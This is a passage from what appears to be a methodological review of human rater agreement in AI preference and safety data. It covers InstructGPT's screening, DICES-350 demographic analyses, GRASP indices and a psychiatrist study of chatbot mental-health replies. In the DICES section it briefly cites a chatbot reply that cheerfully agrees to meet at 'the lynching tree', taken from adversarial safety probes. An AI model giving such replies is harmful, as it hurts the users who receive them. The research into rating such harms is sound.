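For story continuations this gives √(0.17 × 0.49) = 0.29, or 47% agreement. The observed agreement was 44%, give or take 5 points, so the raters may simply have been less careful than the authors. For summaries the formula gives 0.37, or 52% agreement, but the observed agreement was only 38%, give or take 5 points. The raters agreed with one another more than with the authors, as they would if they shared a standard that the authors didn't hold. Stiennon and colleagues describe the same problem in the earlier project, whose raters thought its summaries were good while its researchers thought they were fairly poor.

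In the 2020 project, the three kinds of agreement were nearly equal, so the raters had apparently come to share the researchers' standard. The researchers trained and dismissed raters at the same time, so it's impossible to tell how much of the agreement came from training and how much from dismissals. The distinction hardly matters for that project, because raters who stand in for the researchers should agree with them. The researchers defined a good summary as one they judged to be good, and hired raters only because they couldn't do all the comparisons themselves.

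The aim for InstructGPT was to find raters sensitive to the preferences of different groups. Selecting people who agree with a small team of researchers works against that aim if the groups and the researchers want different things.

Screening raters for agreement after they have labeled the data may not improve the trained model. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out the raters with lower agreement did not improve their reward model, and that their attempts to filter the data generally made it less accurate. These raters had already passed one screen, so the result doesn't apply to unscreened raters. But it suggests that the remaining disagreement wasn't mostly carelessness, or at least that the raters who agreed less still provided useful information.

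Guidelines can narrow judgment, just as screening can. Kraus and Kroll retell the case of a UCLA research group that sorted television programs by level of violence. The group pursued high agreement so intently that its coders used a definition of violence few viewers would recognize, which put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

### What held-out raters can show

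Developers can check whether a model has merely learned its raters' tastes by asking people whose judgments were not used in training. Ouyang and colleagues did this in two ways.

OpenAI also hired a separate group of raters from the same vendors without giving them the screening test. These raters preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as strongly as the screened raters did, and they agreed with one another slightly more often. The two groups may have judged different items, but the result casts some doubt on the idea that screening produced the agreement.

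They also split the raters who produced the training data into five groups, trained reward models on four, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters they had learned from and 69.6% of the choices of the fifth group. The small drop shows that the models did not depend much on particular raters' quirks. But all five groups had passed the same screen, so the experiment can't show how well the models would predict the choices of applicants who failed it.

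The unscreened group comes closer to testing that, but the comparison was easy. The largest InstructGPT model beat GPT-3 in 85% of direct comparisons, a gap wide enough for people with quite different standards to notice. Two raters could each prefer InstructGPT on 85% of prompts and still disagree on as many as 30% of them. A harder test would include people from elsewhere and some of the rejected applicants, and compare their choices with those of the screened raters item by item.

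### Whether training carries over to a new task

If training gives raters a stable idea of quality, they should agree about as often however a developer asks the question, and they should disagree over the same difficult items. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this on 720 items from Anthropic's dataset, each a conversation with two possible responses. They recruited 33 graduate students in computer science, trained them for an hour, and kept the instructions deliberately general. The students scored each response separately from 1 to 5. At a different time, they compared the same two responses side by side, chose one or neither, and said whether the one they chose was a little or much better. Two students judged each item in both formats.

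Agreement on which response was better hardly depended on the format. Weighted kappa was 0.40 when the students compared the responses directly and 0.38 when Dsouza and Kovatchev inferred the preference from separate scores. Developers usually prefer comparisons because they expect them to be more reliable, but this experiment does not support that expectation. Both figures are not far below the 0.44 that OpenAI's raters reached after paid training, feedback and dismissals, although the tasks differ too much for a strict comparison.

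The students disagreed over mostly different items in the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous when the two students' scores were at least 3 points apart. The overlap between the ambiguous items in the two formats was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with a little over 0.1 for unrelated sets of about these sizes. When the same student judged the same two responses in both formats, the verdicts matched only 60% of the time. The survey also cites Bansal and colleagues, who found that preferences inferred from ratings often contradict those from rankings.

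Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the item. This seems too strong, because nobody repeated the same format. When people compared the same two chatbot answers again after three days, in the same format, they changed their choice about a third of the time, so some of the 40% mismatch must be ordinary inconsistency. Disagreement between only two students is also a noisy sign that an item is hard, so it is safer to conclude that a developer can't identify the hard items from one such disagreement. The experiment also provides little evidence about which people to hire, since Dsouza and Kovatchev compared the students with language models, not with other people. The models mostly agreed with one another at kappas above 0.8, and the few items that divided them were almost entirely different from the ones that divided the students.

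Agreement can depend on format even among experienced raters. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) worked with six in-house raters at Google who had judged summaries for at least six months. Three of them judged each document. Their average kappa was 0.59 when they used a familiar screen to pick the best of five summaries. The researchers then designed a new screen in consultation with the raters and asked them to rank as many of the best summaries as they liked. Kappa fell to 0.46 and recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 judgments. The documents, the screen and the task all changed at once, so the cause of the drop is uncertain, but the raters' experience did not prevent it.

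The results for individual raters show a risk in screening raters for agreement. On the old screen, one rater averaged a kappa of 0.44 with the others, while everyone else averaged between 0.56 and 0.63. A developer who screened for agreement would have dropped that person first. On the new screen, the same rater averaged 0.46, the third highest of the six, and the rater who had led on the old screen was one of the two lowest.

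Gooding and colleagues also noticed a drawback of close working relationships. All six raters praised the new screen's highlighting tool, but one had never used it. The researchers suspect that raters who depend on an employer may say what they think the employer wants to hear. The same pressure could presumably affect judgments when raters know which answer the employer prefers.

### Two panels of three

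Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) give a detailed example of a small panel in *PADMÉ*. Their method produces pairs of customer-service conversations between an AI agent and a simulated user, and labels which one is better on friendliness, clarity or success in solving the problem. To check 150 of these labels, they asked six colleagues at the software company Uniphore, three engineers and three computer science researchers. All six had experience with AI agents and read the same definitions and guidelines. They worked in two panels of three, and each panel judged 75 pairs.

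The panels differed even under conditions close to the best case for this view, with technically skilled raters from one company using written criteria to make a simple choice between two options.

| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha (95% interval) | 0.45 (0.29–0.60) | 0.24 (0.09–0.38) |
| Unanimous votes | 59% | 44% |
| Kappa for each pair of raters | 0.63, 0.41, 0.32 | 0.34, 0.27, 0.12 |

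The panels judged different items and their intervals overlap, so the difference between them may come from harder conversations in the second panel or from chance. But everyone within a panel judged the same items. Kappa in the first panel ranged from 0.32 to 0.63 depending on the pair of raters, so a developer who had hired only two of them could have reported either figure.

Some of the disagreement was probably guesswork. Alpha was 0.55 on the 41 pairs of conversations where all three raters said they were certain and 0.27 on the rest. But the two raters with a kappa of 0.12 were both certain about 37 pairs and chose opposite sides on 10 of them. That is hard to explain by inattention. More likely, they understood the criteria differently.

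The size of the panel also limits what the check can establish. Alpha for the two panels combined was 0.35. If all the raters were equally accurate and erred independently on equally hard items, this implies that each was right about 80% of the time and a majority of three about 89%. Chang and colleagues report that their labels, after filtering, matched the majority on 84.6% of pairs. Even perfect labels would have matched it on only about 89%, so most of the disagreements could be due to the panel's errors.

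### What developers report

Casper and colleagues complained in 2023 that developers seldom report agreement. The four early projects did report it, and so have several open datasets since, including HelpSteer3-Preference, which had a kappa of 0.890 after filtering. *TaP* (2025), which presents an automatic method for generating preference data, reports that human raters agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples, which would be a kappa of about 0.6 if the choices were balanced. None of these recent figures describes the raters used for a leading commercial model.

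The published numbers are also hard to compare. Bai and colleagues measured agreement between raters and researchers, Ouyang and colleagues measured agreement among raters, and Nvidia measured agreement among the ratings left after filtering. Filtering alone can make a large difference. When Dsouza and Kovatchev removed the 10–13% of items with the widest disagreements, kappa for the direct comparisons rose from 0.40 to 0.64, with the same raters and training. They published both values, so readers can see the filter's effect. Chang and colleagues likewise published the kappa for every pair of raters as well as the average of 0.35, so readers can see that one pair agreed at 0.63 and another at 0.12.

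## The view that the make-up of the panel decides the answer

Clearer guidelines might have reconciled the two Uniphore raters who were certain of opposite answers. But on a third view, no amount of care can remove some disagreements, because people judge harm and quality by their own experience, which differs between social groups. A majority vote then mostly reflects the opinion of whichever group has the most raters on the panel. Adding more raters from that group makes the result more stable but no closer to what other groups think.

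### One conversation and two possible panels

Much of the evidence comes from DICES-350, a dataset that Google researchers built to compare groups of raters. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (*DICES Dataset*, 2023) took 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming for equal numbers in twelve groups (three age bands by four racial groups), and every rater judged all 350 conversations. They then removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rating suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 (25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial). Because each conversation has so many ratings, researchers can compare groups on a single conversation, or draw small panels from the data and see how they would have voted.

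Raters answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, such as whether it was harmful, biased or misleading. A single "yes" made the rater's overall verdict "unsafe", so occasional mistakes add up. A rater who wrongly answers "yes" to 2% of the questions, at random, will call 28% of safe conversations unsafe. About a third of all verdicts in DICES-350 were "unsafe", so some of the disagreement may come from this rule rather than the raters' values.

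In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues single out a conversation in which the user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure. Nine of the 25 White raters (36%) called it unsafe, compared with 16 of the 23 Black raters (70%). Homan and colleagues suggest that generations of racist violence have made Black Americans more sensitive to the reference.

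If the developer had asked three people instead of 104, the earlier formula for a majority of three would give the chance of an "unsafe" verdict, with p now standing for each rater's chance of saying "unsafe". Mixed panels need a slightly longer sum, but the principle is the same.

| Panel of three | Chance that the majority says "unsafe" |
|---|---|
| 3 White raters | 30% |
| 2 White, 1 Black | 45% |
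| 1 White, 2 Black | 64% |
| 3 Black raters | 78% |

The gap between an all-White and an all-Black panel widens as the panels grow, from 34 percentage points with one rater each to 48 with three and 58 with five. If both groups were making random errors around one right answer, the two majorities should move closer together instead.

The percentages are rough because they come from 25 and 23 people. The 95% interval runs from 20% to 55% for White raters and from 49% to 84% for Black raters. At those limits, the majority of an all-White panel of three would say "unsafe" between 11% and 58% of the time, compared with between 49% and 93% for an all-Black panel. Homan and colleagues also picked this conversation as an illustration, and even if the two groups didn't differ at all, a gap this wide would turn up by chance in about 2% of conversations, or roughly seven out of 350. The difference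 is believable mainly because the subject gives Black Americans an obvious reason to react more strongly.

### Testing whether a group stands apart

*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) introduces a four-step procedure for testing whether a group differs from other raters across a whole dataset.

1. Measure in-group cohesion, which is the agreement among the group's own members. The main version uses Krippendorff's alpha.
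2. Measure cross-group cohesion, which is the agreement between the group's members and everyone else. The coefficient, cross-replication reliability, resembles alpha but compares only pairs with one rater from each side.
3. Divide in-group cohesion by cross-group cohesion. The result is the group association index. It is 1 if members agree with outsiders as much as with one another, and higher if they agree more with one another.
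4. Shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters, leaving everyone's ratings as they were, and recompute the index. Repeat this many times, and count how often a shuffled group gets a more extreme value than the real one.

The shuffling in the last step is called a permutation test. Ordinary significance tests assume independent observations, but here each rater supplies 350 verdicts, and a severe rater is severe throughout. Shuffling raters rather than individual verdicts preserves that pattern.

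Testing many groups creates false alarms. Prabhakaran and colleagues computed 20 indices for DICES-350, and their test counts only the tail on the side where the observed value lies. A 5% threshold therefore flags about 10% of groups, or 2 out of 20, when there is no real effect. They report results with and without the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows so that only about 5% of the accepted findings should be false.

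| Group in DICES-350 | Raters | In-group | Cross-group | Index | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 | yes, after correction |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 | only before correction |
| All Latine raters | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 | only before correction |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 | only before correction |
| All Black raters | 23 | 0.193 | 0.181 | 1.06 | no |
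| All White raters | 25 | 0.145 | 0.159 | 0.91 | no |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 | only before correction |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 | only before correction |

Six of the 20 indices passed the uncorrected threshold, more than expected by chance, but only the index for White men, a group of nine, remained significant after correction. They called conversations safe almost three times as often as unsafe. White women had an index below 1, so a developer who treated White raters as one group would have missed both patterns. Neither White nor Black raters as a whole stood out, despite their split over the lynching conversation.

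Even a significant index doesn't prove that a group has its own standard. Careful raters agree with one another more than with careless outsiders, so their index will exceed 1 even if everyone is aiming at the same answer. Careless raters will get an index below 1 for the same reason. The square-root check from the discussion of OpenAI's 2019 raters can help distinguish a different standard from a difference in care. Men in DICES-350 agreed with one another at 0.187 and women at 0.160, so if they shared a standard, agreement between men and women should be √(0.187 × 0.160) = 0.173. It was 0.175, so there is no sign that men and women as a whole had different standards. The published figures allow only an estimate for White men. The other 95 raters seem to have agreed with one another at about 0.17, so under a shared standard their agreement with the White men should be about 0.19. It was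 0.173, which suggests a partly different standard, but the gap is small.

Age made no detectable difference, with indices between 0.97 and 1.05. This result may be unreliable, because at least one of the papers must have the ages wrong. Prabhakaran and colleagues place 42 of the 104 raters in the oldest age band, while Aroyo and colleagues count only 31 there before removing any raters.

Prabhakaran and colleagues also analyzed D3, in which 4,309 people from 21 countries rated 4,554 social media posts for offensiveness, with about 24 ratings per post. Region mattered most. The indices for Sub-Saharan Africa (1.36), North America (1.31) and Western Europe (1.22) were significant after correction. Those for the Arab countries, Latin America and Oceania, all near 1.15, were significant only before correction, and those for the Indian and Chinese cultural regions were not significant either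 way. Neither men nor women as a whole had a significant index. The 41 raters with another gender had an index of 2.17, which is significant after correction according to the paper's text but only before correction according to its table.

The size of an index can mislead in both directions. Raters aged 18 to 30 passed the corrected test with an index of only 1.07, because a sample of about 2,000 raters makes even a slight difference detectable. The highest index in D3, 2.23, belongs to raters over 50 in the Chinese cultural region, who agreed with one another at 0.137 and with everyone else at 0.061. Both values are close to chance, and the index is high only because it divides the first by the second.

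### Race, gender and age in combination

Homan and colleagues studied the question with a Bayesian multilevel model, which estimates several influences on a rating at once. The model includes a severity level for each rater, a separate level for each conversation, and effects for race, gender, age and education. They fitted it to DICES-350 and 990 further conversations that raters in the United States and India had judged, for a total of 252 raters and about 101,000 ratings.

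Race alone had no clear effect once the model controlled for the other characteristics. For gender alone, the model gave an 89% probability that some difference existed but only 38% that it was large. Combinations of race and gender mattered more. South Asian women were considerably less likely than White raters to call a conversation safe, while East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to call one unsafe. If the Asian women in DICES-350 included both South Asian and East Asian women, that might explain why they agreed with one another so little.

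Age had a strong effect in this model even on its own. Each step to an older age band was associated with an estimated 35% fewer "safe" ratings, although according to a figure caption in the same paper, older raters gave fewer "unsafe" ratings. A difference in strictness need not contradict the flat age results from GRASP, because older people may be stricter on average and still disagree among themselves about which conversations are unsafe.

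With only a level for each rater and each conversation, the model accounted for 58.8% of the variance. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this to 60.4%. Adding the combinations did not raise it further, although predictions for held-out ratings improved slightly. Groups may account for more of the variation than this increase of 1.6 percentage points, because each rater's personal level already includes whatever that rater shares with a group. The comparison shows that a developer who already has many ratings from a person learns little more from that person's demographic profile.

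The groups that stand out change with the material. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024), in *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, had 630 people rate the harmfulness of about 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with its prompt. The raters were split equally among 30 groups, defined by combinations of five ethnicities, three age bands and two genders. This time the index for Black raters as a whole was significant after correction, though only 1.12. The indices for women, White raters and millennials were between 1.04 and 1.06 and were not significant after correction. Combining age and ethnicity again showed stronger patterns, with indices of 1.38 for Black raters of Generation Z and 1.29 for Black millennials.

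The two studies also found opposite patterns of disagreement between experts and other raters. In DICES-350, experts called 30% of the conversations unsafe that the majority of ordinary raters called safe, and the reverse happened for only 4%. Rastogi and colleagues found that about 25% of the images in their study were safe according to most experts but unsafe according to the diverse raters. Many of these images involved stereotypes or bias, which suggested to the researchers that the experts' safety policy had gaps. A developer therefore can't assume that a group's behavior on text will carry over to images, or that experts are always stricter.

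In the image study, most of the average differences between groups of raters were small when comparing two individuals. Women rated images as more harmful than men did, with a mean score of 1.08 for women and 0.85 for men on a scale from 0 to 4. But the probability that a randomly chosen woman gave a higher score than a randomly chosen man was only 0.55, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater was 0.57.

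### How little a group reveals about one rater

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of its members. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether raters' demographic groups help to predict their individual ratings. They used data from 5,002 Americans, who made 111,780 judgments about whether online comments were toxic. Their basic model had one shared component for reading the comment and a separate output layer for each rater. They then added a layer shared by all raters of the same gender, age band, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled raters among the groups, which kept the extra layer but made the groups meaningless.

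Using the real groups did not improve accuracy. The accuracy score is the average of separate scores for toxic and non-toxic comments, where 100 is perfect. For men, it was 68.0 without groups, 67.7 with real groups and 67.6 with shuffled ones. For women, it was 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4 respectively. No difference for any group was statistically significant.

This was a hard test for demography because the model had about 22 ratings from each person and could learn individual habits from them. Orlikowski and colleagues also used only one attribute at a time, and they acknowledged that groups such as "men" might be too coarse. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) later removed both limitations. It used five datasets, including DICES-350, and trained a language model to predict each rater's answers from the text and the rater's age, gender, race and education.

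When the test contained new texts but familiar raters, the four attributes improved predictions somewhat, and an identification number for each rater improved them much more. Neither made any real difference when the raters were new. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the attributes helped mainly with raters whose combination of attributes nobody else shared, and hardly at all with raters whose combination was common. The model was therefore using the combination to identify individual raters.

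Failing to predict ratings from demographics is weaker evidence than comparing groups' ratings directly and finding no differences. DICES-350 has only 104 raters, a small number for learning how combinations of race, gender, age and education affect judgment. The result also conflicts with other research. Orlikowski and colleagues cite Fleisig and colleagues (2023), who found that demographic information improved predictions while rater identities made them worse. Still, the same result appeared across five kinds of judgment, from politeness to safety.

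The two bodies of evidence can be reconciled. Race accounts for only about 11% of the variance in whether the 48 Black and White raters said "unsafe" for the lynching conversation, even though Homan and colleagues chose that conversation because the groups differed so much. The rest of the variance lies within the two groups. A gap of 34 points between group averages can therefore be real, and important for a large panel, while most of the variation is between individuals within each group.

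Not all of that individual variation reflects stable opinions. Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023), in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, had 19 people rate conversations twice, four months apart. Eleven changed at least ten answers, and one changed 3,199. A person who seems to disagree with their group might therefore have agreed with it on another day.

### Splits that no grouping explains

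Even with perfect demographic records, a developer may be unable to trace a divided vote to any group. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, studied this with a measure of polarization that compares the highest peak in an item's ratings with any second peak. The measure is 0 for a single peak and 1 for two separate peaks of equal height. For each item, they looked for any set of at least three raters with no polarization among themselves. If no such set exists, grouping the raters by any trait, recorded or not, cannot fully explain the split.

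They found many such items in two datasets with five or six raters per item, and none in DICES. They suspect that a panel of five often lacks enough members of the group that would explain the division. The unexplained polarization may instead come from the size of the panels alone, with no hidden group involved. DICES has three possible answers, so among any seven raters at least three must have given the same one, and those three have no polarization. Because DICES has 70 or more raters per item, it was certain to contain no such items. On a five-point scale, by contrast, five raters who answer 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5 contain no set of three or more whose answers have a single peak.

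Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found that raters' recorded groups, such as race and gender, explained part of the polarization when they pooled evidence from many items. They compared each group with random groups of the same size. Race had a significant effect in three of the four datasets and gender in two, but in DICES-350 the scores were only −0.04 for Black raters and 0.07 for Asian raters, on a scale from −1 to 1. The paper's formula and explanation give the sign opposite meanings, so it is safer to conclude that these groups differed than to say how.

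Small panels are particularly unsuited to this kind of analysis. The polarization measure requires at least three people per group, and five raters from two groups divide three to two at best. The measure became more reliable with more raters per item, but only slightly so beyond 20.

### Three or five seats by quota

A developer might respond by reserving one seat for a White rater, one for a Black rater and one for a rater from the remaining groups. On the lynching conversation, 64% of the remaining raters said "unsafe", so the majority of such a panel would say "unsafe" 61% of the time. The majority of three raters drawn at random from all 104 would do so 63% of the time. The quota makes the share of "unsafe" votes slightly less variable, about as much as adding a quarter of a rater would. Its main benefit is ruling out all-White panels, whose majority would say "unsafe" 30% of the time,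 and all-Black panels, whose majority would do so 78% of the time.

One person is also a poor representative of a group. If a developer picks one Black and one White rater at random for this conversation, the Black rater alone says "unsafe" 45% of the time, the White rater alone says it 11% of the time, and the two agree 45% of the time. A developer who took the Black rater's vote as the view of Black Americans would be wrong about the majority in 30% of draws. On most conversations the groups differ less, and this mistake would be more common.

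In any case, a small panel has too few members to represent every relevant group. The evidence suggests that combinations of characteristics matter, and race and gender alone make ten groups in DICES-350. Rastogi and colleagues needed 30 groups. A panel of five can balance one characteristic, or perhaps two with few categories, but it leaves the rest to chance.

Quotas make more sense for the whole pool of raters than for each panel. If a developer divides thousands of items among many people, each group can supply a fixed share of the ratings, and the quirks of individual members will tend to cancel across the dataset. Three permanent raters chosen by quota would bring the same quirks to every label. But pool quotas do not protect a minority opinion on any particular item, since a group that makes up a fifth of the raters will usually lose a majority vote.

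Developers need evidence from the task itself to choose which characteristics to balance. Prabhakaran and colleagues propose starting with a large, varied pool, identifying the groups that rate differently, and then recruiting a smaller pool based on those groups. They rank each characteristic by the highest index of any group within it, which puts race and gender together (1.26) ahead of race alone (1.14) on DICES-350. This ranking favors finer divisions, because the highest of ten noisy values will usually exceed the highest of five. A developer should repeat the comparison on new raters before using it to reserve seats, especially when the group with the highest index has nine members.

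## The view that expert disagreement cannot be averaged away

Instead of balancing demographic groups, a developer could hire specialists, assuming that professional training gives them a shared standard. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with three certified psychiatrists, whose scores agreed poorly. The paper concludes that the psychiatrists held different principles about good care. On this view, averaging their scores produces a standard that none of them holds, and adding more psychiatrists doesn't help.

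### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

The researchers wrote prompts in which imaginary users describe symptoms, and varied how severe the symptoms were and how openly the users described them. The prompts covered ten kinds of risk, such as encouraging suicidal thoughts or reinforcing delusions. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 prompts, producing 360 responses.

The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together going through the scales, rating practice examples and discussing where they differed. Each then scored all 360 responses alone on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written them. The last column of the table gives the Spearman–Brown estimate of how many such raters' scores a developer would have to average to reach a reliability of 0.8.

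| Factor | ICC(2,1) | Alpha | Mean, Rater A | Mean, Rater B | Mean, Rater C | Raters for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 42 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 21 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 18 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 16 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 16 |
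| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 12 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 11 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 10 |

All of the single-rater ICCs are "poor" by Cicchetti's bands. Even when all three psychiatrists' ratings are averaged, the ICC is only 0.223 for boundaries and 0.556 for active listening.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about psychosis and suicide. Jafari and colleagues measured disagreement as the average distance of the scores from their mean, which was 0.602 points for responses that might reinforce hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.564 for delusions, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. They describe suicide and self-harm as the most divisive topics, but disagreement was slightly higher for hallucinations in their table.

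The gap between suicide and ADHD is 0.137 points, with a 95% interval from 0.024 to 0.256. This is modest evidence, since each topic had only 36 responses and the researchers compared two topics near opposite ends of a list of ten. Even if all ten were equally divisive, two of them could easily differ this much. Disagreement also varied with the model being judged. On boundaries, the average distance was 0.921 for GPT-5 and no more than 0.758 for any other model, so a developer can't assume that a panel's agreement on one model will hold for another.

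The eight factors also overlap. Scores for the severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.91, so the psychiatrists were in effect making one judgment twice. Rater B's scores for empathy and boundaries correlated at 0.90, while Rater A's correlated at 0.40.

### Why alpha is below zero

Jafari and colleagues interpret the alpha of −0.203 on boundaries as disagreement worse than chance, writing that "when one rater scored high, others systematically scored low." Rater C may have disliked the responses that Rater A preferred, or may have given lower scores than A to almost everything. The published figures fit the second explanation better.

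Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses (92%). C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that A scored 4 (96%) and to 169 of the other 190 (89%). C's score therefore depended very little on A's, so the 2s that C gave to A's 4s are weak evidence of direct opposition.

Alpha can be negative in this situation because of how it defines chance. Two scores for the same response always come from different raters, but two scores drawn at random from the whole dataset come from the same rater about a third of the time, and one rater's scores tend to be alike. Suppose that A always gives a 4, B always a 3 and C always a 2. The squared differences between the raters are 1, 1 and 4, so the observed disagreement Dₒ, which is their average, is 2. In the whole dataset, about a third of the pairs come from a single rater and don't differ, which lowers the expected disagreement Dₑ to about 1.33. Alpha is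 then 1 − 2/1.33 = −0.5, even though no two raters ranked the responses in opposite orders.

Real scores vary more than this. If each psychiatrist's scores varied randomly around their average in the table, with a standard deviation of 0.7 (about that of Rater A), alpha would be about −0.26. Differences between the psychiatrists' averages are therefore enough to explain the paper's alpha of −0.203. The comparison is rough because it calculates alpha from squared differences, and the paper doesn't specify which distance it uses.

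The ICC is more direct evidence that the psychiatrists weren't systematically reversing one another's rankings. On boundaries it was 0.087, with a 95% interval from 0.051 to 0.123, and it can be positive only if the raters tend, on average, to order the responses the same way. It is so low mainly because R, the variance between raters' levels, is about 0.82. Each psychiatrist's own scores probably have an average variance between 0.3 and 0.7. If so, a consistency ICC, which ignores level, would be roughly 0.2 to 0.3. The psychiatrists' agreement on the order of responses would then still be weak for boundaries, but about as good as it was for the other factors.

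### Three outlooks and three people

After the ratings, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes and identified three clinical outlooks. Rater A put safety first, asking whether a response could hurt someone and largely accepting those that couldn't. Rater B cared most about whether the user would seek help, and counted a safe but cold response as a failure if it made the person close the chat. Rater C stressed culture and circumstances, and thought a chatbot should state its limits because it can't determine who the user is or what help they can get.

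These outlooks help explain the scores on boundaries. Rater C gave high marks only to responses that reminded the user they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues consider both positions defensible. They doubt that further discussion would help, because one psychiatrist would have to give up a clinical philosophy, and longer calibration might produce conformity instead of independent judgment. Rater B said, "There's no blood test for a good response," and Jafari and colleagues also question whether a correct answer exists.

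But some of the disagreement may come from the rubric. It defines a 2 on boundaries as having no disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment. A 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation of professional care where needed. Many responses may have fitted neither description, because they recommended professional care and didn't overstep but never mentioned being an AI. Rater C seems to have given these a 2 and Rater A a 4. The researchers could have asked separately whether a response says it comes from an AI, which both psychiatrists could check, and whether it should say so. The second is the question of principle, on which more calibration might indeed be useless.

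The paper also appears to misread Rater C's harm scores. In the rubric, 5 means no foreseeable harm, and C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 were the highest of the three raters. The paper takes high scores to mean more harm and concludes that C saw the responses as both more dangerous and less adequate than the others did. That would mean C thought nearly every response was almost certain to cause serious harm, which is hard to believe of ordinary commercial chatbots. More likely, C saw the least danger and Rater B the most. C could still have found the responses safe but inadequate, so this doesn't undermine the interviews, but it does mean that C wasn't consistently the strictest rater, although the paper's account suggests otherwise.

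The study had only one rater for each outlook, so it can't separate the effect of outlook from other differences between the raters. Rater A had four years of clinical experience, B had thirteen and C had eight, and they also differed in specialty and in the kinds of therapy they practiced. The researchers analyzed the interviews specifically to explain patterns in the scores, and they asked the psychiatrists why their ratings had differed. People can usually find a principle to justify a choice they have already made, so the psychiatrists' answers may not show what caused the differences.

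A stronger test would recruit several psychiatrists for each outlook, ask them to state it before they rated anything, and check whether those who shared an outlook agreed more with one another than with the rest. GRASP makes the same comparison for demographic groups. The psychiatrists should also rate some responses twice. In this study, they rated each response only once, so it is unknown how often they would have changed their own ratings.

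Ignorance could also explain some of the disagreement about suicide. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide only slightly better than chance. If psychiatrists can't tell which patients are in danger, they will estimate the harm of a response differently even when they have the same values. Averaging can reduce that kind of disagreement.

### Whether more experts would help

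In *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, Jafari says that having "3, 10, or 1,000" experts makes no difference to a developer if they disagree. According to the article, the researchers polled over 100 psychiatrists at the American Psychiatric Association's annual meeting, and their answers about safety, empathy and correctness were almost evenly split.

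The poll makes it less likely that the three original psychiatrists were unusual. But Stanford HAI doesn't give the wording of the questions or the number of votes for each answer. The researchers may have chosen responses that had already divided the original panel, and psychiatrists who were guessing would also split evenly. The poll doesn't show whether psychiatrists who share an outlook vote alike.

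More experts would make the average more reliable. Jafari and colleagues report a single-rater ICC of 0.269 when all eight factors are pooled, which implies that averaging the scores of about 11 psychiatrists would give a reliability of 0.8. Eleven is probably too few, because the pooled ICC is higher than the ICC for six of the eight factors. The pooled ICC treats each score on each factor as a separate item, so a general tendency to score relevance higher than boundaries, for instance, counts as a real difference between items. For boundaries alone, the developer would need 42 psychiatrists to reach the same reliability.

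The poll could produce a reliable average even if the psychiatrists disagreed widely. If 100 psychiatrists rated a response on the five-point scale and 20 chose each score, the average would be 3, with a standard error of only 0.14. Another 100 psychiatrists from the same population would almost certainly produce a similar average.

Estimates such as 11 and 42 are also much less certain than the paper's narrow intervals suggest. The researchers calculated those intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new datasets at random from the original, with replacement, and recomputing the coefficient each time. They don't say whether they redrew raters or only responses. If they had redrawn the three raters, one dataset in nine would have contained the same psychiatrist three times and shown perfect agreement, pushing the upper limits to 1. The upper limit for boundaries is 0.123, so they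 must have redrawn only responses.

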